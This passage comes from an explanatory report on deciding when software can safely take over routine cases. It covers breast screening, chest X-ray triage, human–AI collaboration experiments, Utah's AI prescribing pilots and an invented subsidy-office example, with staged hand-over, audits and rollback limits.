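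The other 3,022 recalls were false alarms. Only 1.5% of the recalled women in this group had cancer, against 14.9% of all recalled women in the study. Automation would have missed 45 cancers and spared about 67 healthy women a recall for each one. If a missed cancer is as bad as $r$ false alarms, and the saved readings have no value, the break-even weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{3{,}022}{45\,r} \approx \frac{67}{r}.$$

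With $r$ = 20, this is 3.4, so the false alarms alone could justify automation. With $r$ = 35, it is 1.9. With $r$ = 162, the estimate from the American trial, it is 0.4, and the value of the saved readings would have to justify automation.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tagged examinations had gone unread. For each result below, both figures compare the software group with the control group, whose radiologists read without the software.

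| | As the study was run | Tagged examinations unread |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 17.6% more | 16.7% more |
| Women recalled | 2.5% fewer | 15.0% fewer |
| Biopsies | 8.2% more | 5.8% more |

Detection hardly fell because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the software group were in tagged examinations. As in Córdoba, the software improved detection in the other examinations. If a radiologist passed an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists found 204 cancers after such alerts. A programme can use these alerts whether or not it automates the tagged examinations, so only the reduction in recalls and reading time can be attributed to automation. At the measured reading speeds, automating the tagged examinations would save about 46% of the software group's reading time, although they made up 59%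 of its examinations.

### Readers who could see the tag

The count of 45 cancers may be too low because many of the radiologists knew that the software had tagged an examination as normal. They could have looked less carefully and missed cancers they would otherwise have found. The two groups give some indication of how much this matters:

| Examinations tagged "normal" | Software group | Control group |
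|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| False alarms per cancer | 94 | 45 |
| Break-even weight with $r$ = 20 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the software group would have found 36 cancers in tagged examinations instead of 20, so the tag may have led them to overlook about 16. But they recalled slightly more of these women than the control group did, which one wouldn't expect of careless readers. A difference this large in cancers found would also arise by chance about 6% of the time.

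The groups also differed in other ways, because the radiologists chose when to use the software. They could see the tag in their list of examinations before opening one. Some read the tagged examinations in the software's viewer and the rest in their usual viewer, partly because the new viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. So some of the control group's readers may have seen the tag too. For more than half of the women in the software group, only one of the two radiologists used the software.

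To estimate what software would miss, a planner should therefore use the control group's figures or, preferably, a study like the one in Córdoba, where the standard readers worked without the software. With $r$ = 20, a planner with λ = 3 would automate based on all the German data but not based on the control group alone, unless the saved readings were worth enough to justify it.

The German count also leaves out cancers that everyone missed. The researchers followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to record a diagnosis after a recall but too short to count interval cancers. They plan to count those after two to three years. The maker, Vara, updated the underlying AI models three times during the study, so the 45 cancers reflect several versions, and the next version could miss more or fewer. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

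### Chest X-rays

Clearing chest X-rays is harder because software has to rule out many different conditions, and far more of the patients have something wrong. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial software on past X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who didn't know the software's answers, judged 1,231 X-rays abnormal and 730 normal.

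The researchers set the software to catch 99.9%, 99% or 98% of the abnormal X-rays. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* gives the number the software caught at each setting, so readers can calculate the errors among the cleared X-rays.

| Abnormal X-rays caught | X-rays cleared | Coverage | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | Error rate among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
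| 99.9% | 180 | 9% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 356 | 18% | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98% | 409 | 21% | 24 | 5.9% |

Even when the machine catches 98% of abnormal X-rays, one in 17 of the patients it clears has an abnormal X-ray. Lowering the catch rate from 99% to 98% is not worthwhile, because it clears only 53 more X-rays and 12 of those (23%) are abnormal. A planner who looks only at the average error rate of 5.9% will not notice the higher rate among the added X-rays.

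A subset with no errors would contain at most 179 X-rays, or 9% of the total, compared with 44% of photographs in the first retinopathy test. But many of the errors were minor. When the software caught at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, it missed no more critical findings than the hospitals' radiology reports had.

The reports had caught 87.2% of the abnormal X-rays. When the researchers set the software to catch the same share, it missed as many as the reports did, but its misses were more serious. A radiologist graded them without knowing who had made which:

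| Seriousness of the missed finding | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| All | 158 | 158 |

If every miss counts the same, the break-even weight for these errors is 1. If only critical misses count, the weight is 14/27, or about 0.5. A planner who thinks a machine's error is no worse than a person's should still prefer the radiologists here, because the software's errors do more harm.

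In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner suggests that radiologists make fewer serious mistakes because, unlike the software, they take the patient's clinical situation into account. Plesner concludes that software that reports X-rays as normal by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. The Danish study tested thresholds for this, but the researchers chose them and measured the results on the same X-rays, and they called for a test on new patients.

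### A year of silent testing in British hospitals

British hospitals had already started using this kind of software. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, analysed a system for patients referred by their family doctors. The hospitals were using it as decision support, despite the words "Autonomously Reporting" in the title. The system returned results in seven seconds on average, and the researchers estimated that it could remove 20% of chest X-rays from radiologists' workload.

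In a later, larger test at five NHS hospital sites, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran software on 63,083 X-rays over 12 months. The trial was silent, so the software's answers didn't affect patients' care. The software classified 12,422 of the X-rays as normal, and experts identified 31 clinically significant misses. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* shows that the Danish researchers had used an earlier version of the same product.

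Storey and colleagues reported a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 significant misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. But the software classified 50,661 of those as abnormal, so radiologists would still read them if a hospital automated the rest. A hospital planning this needs the error rate among the automated X-rays, which is 31/12,422, or 0.25%. That is about one significant miss per 400 X-rays, five times the published rate.

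The count of 31 also depends on how the researchers checked the answers. The published rates imply that the software called about 750 X-rays normal when a language program had labelled the radiologist's report abnormal. Experts reviewed these disagreements, excluded 412 labelling errors and judged 31 of the remaining misses to be clinically significant. This review was a sensible way to avoid counting the language program's mistakes as the software's errors, but it leaves out findings that both the radiologist and the software missed.

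The trial can't provide a break-even weight either, because the radiologists' reports were the starting point for judging the software. On errors alone, automation at λ = 1 would be justified only if radiologists made at least 31 equally serious errors on the same 12,422 X-rays. At λ = 3, the minimum would be 93 errors, or about one in 134 X-rays.

### Why the same software can be safer elsewhere

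The software's error rate among cleared X-rays is high partly because so many of the patients were ill. Let $p$ be the share of abnormal X-rays, $m$ the share of those that the software wrongly clears, and $c$ the share of normal X-rays that it correctly clears. The error rate in the automated set is then

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)c}.$$

In the British trial, about 47% of X-rays had reports labelled as abnormal. The software cleared about 2.5% of those and 35% of the normal ones, so 6% of the X-rays it cleared were errors, before the experts' corrections. In a screening programme where only 5% of X-rays were abnormal, the same software would have an error rate of about 0.4% and would clear 33% of all X-rays instead of 20%.

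Preventive chest screening includes such programmes, since *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal images there at 1% to 20%. The calculation assumes that the software would miss the same share of abnormal X-rays in screening, which is optimistic if people who feel well have smaller or fainter abnormalities. Humans also make fewer errors when there is less disease to miss, so a lower error rate for the software doesn't necessarily mean a higher break-even weight.

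## What happens to the human work once the easy cases are gone?

So far, the planner has assumed that people are equally likely to misread a hard case whether or not they also read the easy ones. If they misread more hard cases once the easy ones are automated, the total number of errors can rise even if the algorithm makes none.

In the invented task, people misread 550 of 10,000 cases, or 5.5%. Once the algorithm takes the 4,000 easy cases, people misread 510 of the other 6,000, or 8.5%. Their error rate rises because the easy cases were holding the average down, not because they have become worse at the job. If they did become worse, and their error rate on those 6,000 cases rose by 8%, from 8.5% to 9.2%, they would make about 550 errors, as many as before the easy cases were automated.

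In general, let $f(x)$ be the human error on case $x$ before the easy cases go, and $f'(x)$ the human error afterwards. If the freed readings go unused, automating a zero-error subset $S$ reduces errors only when

$$\sum_{x \in S} f(x) > \sum_{x \in T} [\, f'(x) - f(x) \,].$$

This condition can fail at any λ, so the argument that no finite λ can rule out automating such a subset depends on people doing about as well as before on the remaining cases. If people use the 4,000 freed readings on those cases, their individual accuracy can fall further before the condition fails. If doctors' mistakes are independent, their individual error rates would then have to rise by more than a third to bring the total back to 550.

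### When disease becomes less rare

Clearing normal cases makes disease more common among those that remain. In Córdoba, the two strategies together found cancer in 8 of every 1,000 women. Among the women whose examinations the software didn't clear, the figure was 21 per 1,000.

This could help, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared half of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

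Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, who didn't notice. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of examinations. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the later session. False alarms rose from 20% to 27% of the healthy women, though the rise could be due to chance.

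People who expect to find nothing tend to stop searching sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous image suspicious. The second habit is a higher threshold for suspicion, and lowering it means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. If both changes that Evans and colleagues measured occurred at Córdoba's rate of 21 cancers per 1,000, radiologists would find about four more cancers per 1,000 women and raise about 69 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer found. That would be only just worthwhile if a missed cancer is as bad as 18 to 35 false alarms, the range from the Dutch data.

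The real change would probably be much smaller. Cancer went from 1% to 50% of cases in the experiment, but only from 0.8% to 2.1% in Córdoba. Evans and colleagues thought their inserted cases, which raised the share from 0.3% to 1%, were too few to affect how radiologists read. To reach even 10% in Córdoba, the software would have to clear about 92% of examinations. The laboratory session also differed from the clinic in that no patient's care depended on it. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A planner shouldn't count on sharper attention to justify automation in breast screening.

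People may also change their answers because they know what kind of case the algorithm has removed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this with people who judged whether statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o could also estimate the probability that each statement was true. Suppose GPT-4o approves every statement it rates above 58% and people judge the rest. People who judged the full mix without help were right on 61.2% of those remaining statements. The paper predicts that this would rise to 65.3% if people knew that the likely true statements had been removed, because they would expect more of the rest to be false.

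They didn't test that division, but they tested one in which GPT-4o also rejected the likely false statements. People were then right on about 64% of the rest, as expected from their earlier answers. Treating human error as fixed therefore worked when the algorithm removed both likely true and likely false statements. It is riskier in screening, where software removes only people who appear healthy.

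### A day of hard cases

Easy cases also give people a rest. At the reading speeds in the German study, a radiologist who reads a normal mix sees about 30 untagged examinations an hour, and one who reads only untagged examinations sees about 54. The radiologists in the laboratory read 100 mammograms in about three hours and missed fewer cancers than in the clinic, so a dense session isn't necessarily harmful. But they did this only once, and radiologists in a clinic would have to do it every day.

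The effect on skill could take years to appear. Radiologists learn how much healthy breasts vary by looking at thousands of them, and a trainee who sees only what the software didn't clear may mistake a harmless variation for disease. Experienced readers could also get out of practice at routine cases, which matters if the software fails and they have to read those cases again. The fact-checkers in the experiment typically worked for about 45 minutes, which is too short to test whether skill fades. A planner can reduce the risk by still sending some of the cleared cases to people, though this means automation saves fewer readings.

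Habits can change sooner. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) finds that radiologists' pattern of agreement with software for blood clots in the lungs changed over time as they used it while treating real patients. An estimate of human error from before the software arrived may therefore soon be out of date.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use their method of inserting old cases with known answers. This would show whether people are getting better or worse at the cases they still handle, but it requires many inserted cases. With 50 inserted cancers, a measured miss rate of 30% could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

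### Should people see the algorithm's answer?

A planner also has to decide whether people should see the algorithm's output on the cases they keep. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Each radiologist worked with and without the software's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five chest specialists provided the reference answer.

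The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its output didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the reference answer by 4%. The software's output helped radiologists when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, but made them less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. If a planner automates the high-confidence cases, people are left with the cases where the output misleads them.

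The researchers explain the harm by how radiologists combined the two opinions. The model that fitted best was roughly

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = 0.88 \log(\text{own odds}) + 0.26 \log\frac{\text{software's odds}}{\text{usual odds}},$$

where the usual odds are those for an average patient. Two independent opinions should both have a weight of 1, so the radiologists gave the software too little. But the two opinions weren't independent, since both came largely from the same X-ray.

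Suppose that 15% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts one patient's chance at 30%. The software gives 40% because of the same shadow. Its answer adds no new information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%, but the equation raises it to 40%. The typical radiologist in the study treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, and so would recommend follow-up above 33%. Seeing the software's answer would therefore change the decision from no follow-up to follow-up.

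The researchers then calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the software for one finding, cloudy areas in the lung, pricing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the software should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the software's output. Few cases should go to a radiologist who does see it, though this might change with training, as the participants saw only 50 practice examples. The software also dates from 2019, and a better one would have changed how the cases were divided.

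The fact-checking experiment had similar results. In its second stage, 2,000 people judged statements under several arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those nobody read.

| Arrangement | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% | 0 s |
| People decide everything, without its output | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything, with its output | 72.3% | 45 s |
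| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people the rest without its output | 74.7% | 16 s |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people the rest with its output | 74.9% | 20 s |

Showing people GPT-4o's output helped a lot when they had to decide every case, but made almost no difference once the cases with high-confidence answers were automated. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident answer, and spent about 40% less time on a statement GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on one it rated as equally likely to be true or false.

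Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. As the algorithm improves, a planner with λ = 1 may find the human set hardly worth the expense, while one who weights algorithmic errors more heavily would keep more of it.

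Breast screening results seem to contradict the chest X-ray study, since radiologists in Córdoba found 41 more cancers in the examinations they read with the software's help. The type of output may explain the difference. Screening software can mark a suspicious area, as it did in the German study, and so show radiologists something they have overlooked, which a probability alone can't do. A planner might therefore show the marks and leave out uncertain probabilities, but should test this on the programme's own readers.

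It may also help to give advice only when people need it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked people online to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions and compared different ways of advising them. People did best with an algorithm designed for people who would follow it only when unsure. With its advice, they did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. This fits the chest X-ray study, where the output helped uncertain radiologists but worsened the performance of those who were confident that a disease was absent. A clinic could ask radiologists to record their own opinion first and show them the software's answer only if they are unsure.

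### When a combination beats the better side

According to the business school MIT Sloan, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments and found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The marketing site Martech Zone puts the gap at 0.23 standard deviations. It also says the combinations did worse than "either working alone", which is a misreading. A person helped by a much better AI can do worse than the AI alone but still better than they would without it.

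Combining people with AI was more promising where people outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content. A person who is better at the task overall may also be better at judging when to follow the AI.

This is evidence against giving people an AI's answer and expecting to get the strengths of both, but we can learn little from it about dividing the cases between them. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* notes that only three of the experiments split the work between people and AI according to what each did best. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they don't cover recent models.

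A large field experiment had a better result. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied an American child protection agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random subset of 4,681 reported families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would later place a child in foster care. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

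Children in families with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families. The improvement was concentrated in complex reports, including ones where workers had expressed uncertainty.

The score came from past records, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported, so their information overlapped less than when a radiologist and software analyze the same X-ray. The workers' notes suggest that the score freed them from searching through a family's history, so they could discuss what had changed. They also knew what went into the score, and they decided as a group.

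Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. They couldn't test this directly, because the law didn't allow an algorithm to decide by itself. The planner's model can include this kind of help by using a lower $f$ for the cases people keep. But if workers have important information that the algorithm lacks in nearly every case, few cases may be worth automating.

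### Does the freed time go to the hard cases?

The social workers got better results from the same total effort by shifting it to cases where it did more good. An organisation that automates its easy cases can redirect its staff's effort in the same way, or it can cut its staff.

Suppose there are $c$ readings per case at first and the algorithm takes a share α of the cases. If the budget stays the same and people spread it evenly, each remaining case gets $c/(1-\alpha)$ readings. If the organisation cuts the budget in proportion, each still gets $c$. The cut therefore adds

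$$\sum_{x \in T} \left[\, f(x,c) - f\!\left(x, \tfrac{c}{1-\alpha}\right) \right]$$

errors. The 3.5% error rate that Raghu and colleagues achieved for retinopathy depended on keeping all the doctors' effort, so a hospital that cut it shouldn't expect the same result.

In the invented task, with λ = 10 and the easy cases automated, the planner can use the freed readings where they prevent the most errors. If doctors' mistakes are independent, the totals are:

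| Freed readings kept | Errors |
|---|---|
| No automation | 550 |
| 0 of 4,000 | 510 |
| 2,000 of 4,000 | 414 |
| 4,000 of 4,000 | 364 |

If the organisation cuts all 4,000 readings, 146 of the 186 errors that automation could have prevented will still happen. It will also have no spare readings if people do become worse at the remaining cases. If it cuts only half the readings, just 50 of those errors will still happen, because the readings it keeps go to the hard cases first. If doctors all misread the same images, the organisation might as well cut all the readings and save the money.

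In the chest X-ray study, the division with the fewest weighted errors saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. The researchers counted this as a saving, but at $10 a reading it would pay for a second reading for about half of the patients.

The Córdoba and Swedish trials counted how many readings the software saved, which doesn't show what a clinic would do with the time. Managers can easily see a smaller wage bill, but the errors that extra readings would have prevented don't appear in any account. To find out where the time went, a planner can compare how long experts spend on cases with similar triage scores before and after automation. If experts aren't spending longer on those cases, and the saved time isn't going to other patients, the organisation has probably used the savings to cut its budget.

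## How can a planner decide that a group of cases is safe enough to hand over?

The decision takes nine steps, and their order matters because a planner who has already seen the results can usually find a weight, definition or threshold that makes them look acceptable.

| Step | Usual mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State λ and who chose it | Nobody writes the value down | Every publicised error restarts the argument about how safe is safe enough |
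| 2. Define the eligible cases | The definition relies on words like "routine" | Staff add exclusions after the launch |
| 3. Estimate human error on those cases | The planner uses people's overall error rate | The algorithm passes although people do better on the same cases |
| 4. Fix the threshold | The planner looks only at the average error of the automated set | Most errors lie just inside the threshold |
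| 5. Test on fresh cases, group by group | Somebody adjusts the threshold after seeing the results | The algorithm does worse in use than in the test |
| 6. Run the algorithm silently beside people | People can see its answers | People agree with it more often than they did before they could see them |
| 7. Hand over in stages | A stage ends on a fixed date | The stage contained too few cases to reveal a problem |
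| 8. Audit at random | The planner checks only complaints | The checks find only errors that somebody had a reason to report |
| 9. Set limits that return cases to people | The people who would take them have left | Managers loosen a limit the first time the algorithm crosses it |

In an invented example, a public office receives 100,000 applications a year for a heating subsidy and has software that can approve or refuse them. A panel of senior caseworkers supplies the reference answers. The office counts a wrong payment the same as a wrong refusal and puts no value on the time the software saves.

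### Choosing the weight and the cases

The office's board surveys applicants and taxpayers, gets values of λ between 2 and 5, and publishes its decision to use 5.

Utah's first experiment with automated prescribing began without such an agreed standard. The state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no figure for any of them. Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it.

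Stating the weight also clarifies what people disagree about. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI prescribers should be held to very high standards, "just as humans are," and doubted that they could meet them. His position is compatible with λ = 1, since his doubt is about the software's error rate, which evidence can settle.

The office next decides that an application is eligible if the online form is complete, the applicant's income is in the tax register and there is no open dispute. That covers 80,000 applications a year. A computer can check all three conditions before anyone decides the case.

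Utah's newer pilot also has definite limits. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These "hard stops" depend on what patients report, so they won't catch a pregnancy that a patient doesn't mention.

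Doctronic started with a much broader list of about 190 drugs. After the launch, the state removed butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Removing risky drugs is sensible, but doing so at that stage suggests that the original definition was too loose.

### Setting the limit

To estimate human error, the panel re-decides 10,000 past eligible applications. The office ranks them by a triage score, starting with those the software seems least likely to get wrong. Among the top 5,000, caseworkers made 40 errors and the software makes one. Among the next 1,000, caseworkers made 15 and the software makes six.

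The threshold should come after the first 5,000 cases. In the next 1,000, the software makes six errors, which count as 30 because each is weighted five times as heavily as a human error, while caseworkers make 15. A planner who looked only at the total for all 6,000 would miss this, because the software's seven errors count as 35, against 55 for caseworkers.

Caseworkers err on 0.8% of the top 5,000, but in a sample of this size the true rate could be as low as 0.6%. The office limits the software's error rate to a fifth of the lower figure, or 0.12%. If caseworkers err on 5% of all applications, using that rate would have set the limit at 1%, about eight times as high.

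In Utah, the licensing board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision and a chance to catch a wrong dose or a new drug interaction, as Medical Economics (2026) reports. Doctronic argued in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both claims can be true, since a clinician may have the chance to catch a problem but rarely use it. A planner could measure how often clinicians catch a problem during ordinary renewals.

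A planner should also compare the system with people working from the information they normally have. In May 2026, Utah considered whether to require that Doctronic's system have access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of access against what prescribers across the country usually know when they renew a prescription.

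### Testing each group

The office now tests the software on 8,000 fresh applications that meet the threshold. Using the methods described earlier for test sizes, the office can accept up to four errors and still rule out an error rate above 0.12%. The software makes three, so it passes overall. The office had decided in advance to look at the self-employed separately, because their incomes vary more.

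| Applicants | Test cases | Errors | Highest plausible error rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and pensioners | 6,800 | 1 | 0.07% | Hand over |
| Self-employed | 1,200 | 2 | 0.52% | Keep with people |

Applications from the self-employed could still qualify for automation if caseworkers also err much more often on them, but the office would need a separate estimate to show that. For now, it excludes them, which leaves 34,000 applications a year for the software.

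At its highest plausible error rate, the software would make about 24 errors a year on those applications, equivalent to 119 human errors at λ = 5. People would make 204 at their lowest plausible rate. Automation is therefore the better choice even when both assumptions favor people.

### Running the software beside people

For three months, the software decides about 8,500 live applications in the background, while caseworkers decide the same ones without seeing its answers. This can reveal problems missing from past data, such as late tax records or a new version of the form. The panel checks every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. British hospitals ran their silent chest X-ray trial similarly, but experts reviewed only the disagreements.

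In Doctronic's first phase, by contrast, doctors saw the software's recommendation before approving it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the request. At least one of the two doctors supported renewal in 97% of cases.

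The 97% figure overstates accuracy. A second doctor reviewed only the requests that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also judged each request from the information the software had collected. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no reason to object. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

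The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other. This suggests that its recommendations are not unusual, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because two doctors can make the same mistake.

The software passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals, or about 9% of all requests, too cautious. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the state's published data sheet said that caution was welcome in a new system and that the state was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the agreement rates from the first five months will no longer apply, because the software will be approving requests that it previously referred to a doctor.

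About three months after the launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. But a doctor had approved every renewal, so this record doesn't show how safe the software would be without that approval. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

### Handing over in stages

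Both Utah pilots reduce human review gradually:

| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a prescription goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Review of every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5–10%, monthly | At least 10%, monthly |

Under the original agreement, Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 patients in total. Across about 190 drugs, that averages little more than one patient per drug. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group makes the test much more informative. The pilot was still in the first phase seven months after its launch.

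For pilots like Nolla's, the state also requires at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed hard stops before prescriptions can be issued first and reviewed afterward. This is better than advancing a pilot based only on the number of patients, though the stages are still short. Even if none of Nolla's first 500 patients gets a wrong prescription, the true error rate could still be 0.6%. At that rate and λ = 3, automation would be justified only if doctors make mistakes with at least 1.8% of such patients.

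That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also told KSL for its article *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. For drugs that can do more harm, 500 patients would be far too few.

The subsidy office starts with 3,000 applications, and a caseworker checks each one after the software decides it. At the highest plausible error rate, about two of the 3,000 decisions would be wrong. The office expands automation only after completing these checks, even if they take longer than planned.

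### How large should the audit be?

After the full hand-over, the office wants a yearly audit that can rule out an error rate above 0.12%. If the auditors find no errors, 2,500 random cases are enough. But software with a true rate of 0.03%, well within the limit, would make at least one error in a sample of that size about half the time. An audit that allows up to two errors requires 5,250 cases, and software with a 0.03% error rate would pass it in about four years out of five.

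Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80% of the software's errors, the office needs

$$n = \frac{6.3}{0.8 \times 0.0012} \approx 6{,}600$$

cases a year, or 550 a month. The 6.3 is the figure for a test that allows two errors. The audit uses about a fifth of the 34,000 readings that automation saves.

Nearly every case in this audit will be correct, so auditors may stop looking carefully. The office can mix in old applications with known errors, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, to check whether auditors catch 80%.

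A fixed percentage, such as Utah's 10%, can produce a very small audit. If Nolla's software wrote 200 prescriptions a month, doctors would check 240 a year. Even if they found no errors, they could rule out only error rates above 1.25%. A planner should therefore set the number of cases to check first and work out the percentage from that.

Complaints can't replace a random audit because they miss some errors. People who are wrongly refused a subsidy may appeal, but people who are wrongly paid one have little reason to report the mistake. A woman whose cancer the software missed doesn't yet know about the error, so she can't complain.

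### Errors that surface years later

Suppose that final tax data arrive two years after each payment and reveal the remaining errors. If a fault raises the software's error rate from 0.03% to 0.3%, and the office relies on the tax data to notice, the fault will add

$$34{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.0027 \approx 184$$

errors before the first evidence arrives. With 550 audited cases a month, auditors would find about 1.3 errors a month and reach their third after an average of 2.3 months. By then the fault would have added about 17 errors.

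Early error counts are also misleading when errors take time to surface. Suppose missed cancers come to light evenly over the three years after an examination. At the end of a programme's first year, the average examination is only six months old, so about one in six of the missed cancers is known. If doctors have found two, the planner should expect a total of about 12 from that year's examinations.

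The software may change before the full count is available, as it did three times during the German study. A planner should record which version decided each case and keep the images, so that experts can re-read them and later versions can be tested on the same cases.

### Returning cases to people

The office decides in advance that caseworkers will take back all the applications if auditors confirm a third error within a year, if the share of applications that meet the threshold changes sharply in a week, or if the tax register changes its data format. Even good software, with an error rate of 0.03%, will have three confirmed errors in about one year out of five, so the office must expect false alarms.

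It also needs people to take over. Returning 34,000 applications a year means about 2,800 a month, and caseworkers who have moved to other work or left can't decide them. If the office has cut those jobs, it will be under pressure to loosen the limits.

Utah's rules for the acne pilot include a similar return to full review. A severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription.

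The most ambitious arrangement of this type is in breast screening. On 2 September 2026, Vara, which made the software in the German study, announced that it had received a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The mark allows the software to be sold in the European Union, and Vara described it as the first such certification for breast AI anywhere. It covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

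At least one radiologist must read each remaining examination. A programme that now uses two radiologists could therefore also drop the second reading of these examinations, but it would then lose part of the benefit of moving effort to harder cases.

Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, sets a threshold for each site and tracks changes in X-ray equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls. If these move outside defined limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara's announcement gives no figures for the limits.

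Some of these signals reveal a fault much faster than others. If the software normally clears 57% of a site's examinations and then clears 70% of 400 in one week, the change is far too large to be chance. Changes in cancer detection take much longer to spot. A site that screens 20,000 women a year at the German rate finds about 120 cancers, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 11, so a fault that hides 12 cancers in a year could easily look like ordinary variation. Programmes should therefore also have radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared examinations.

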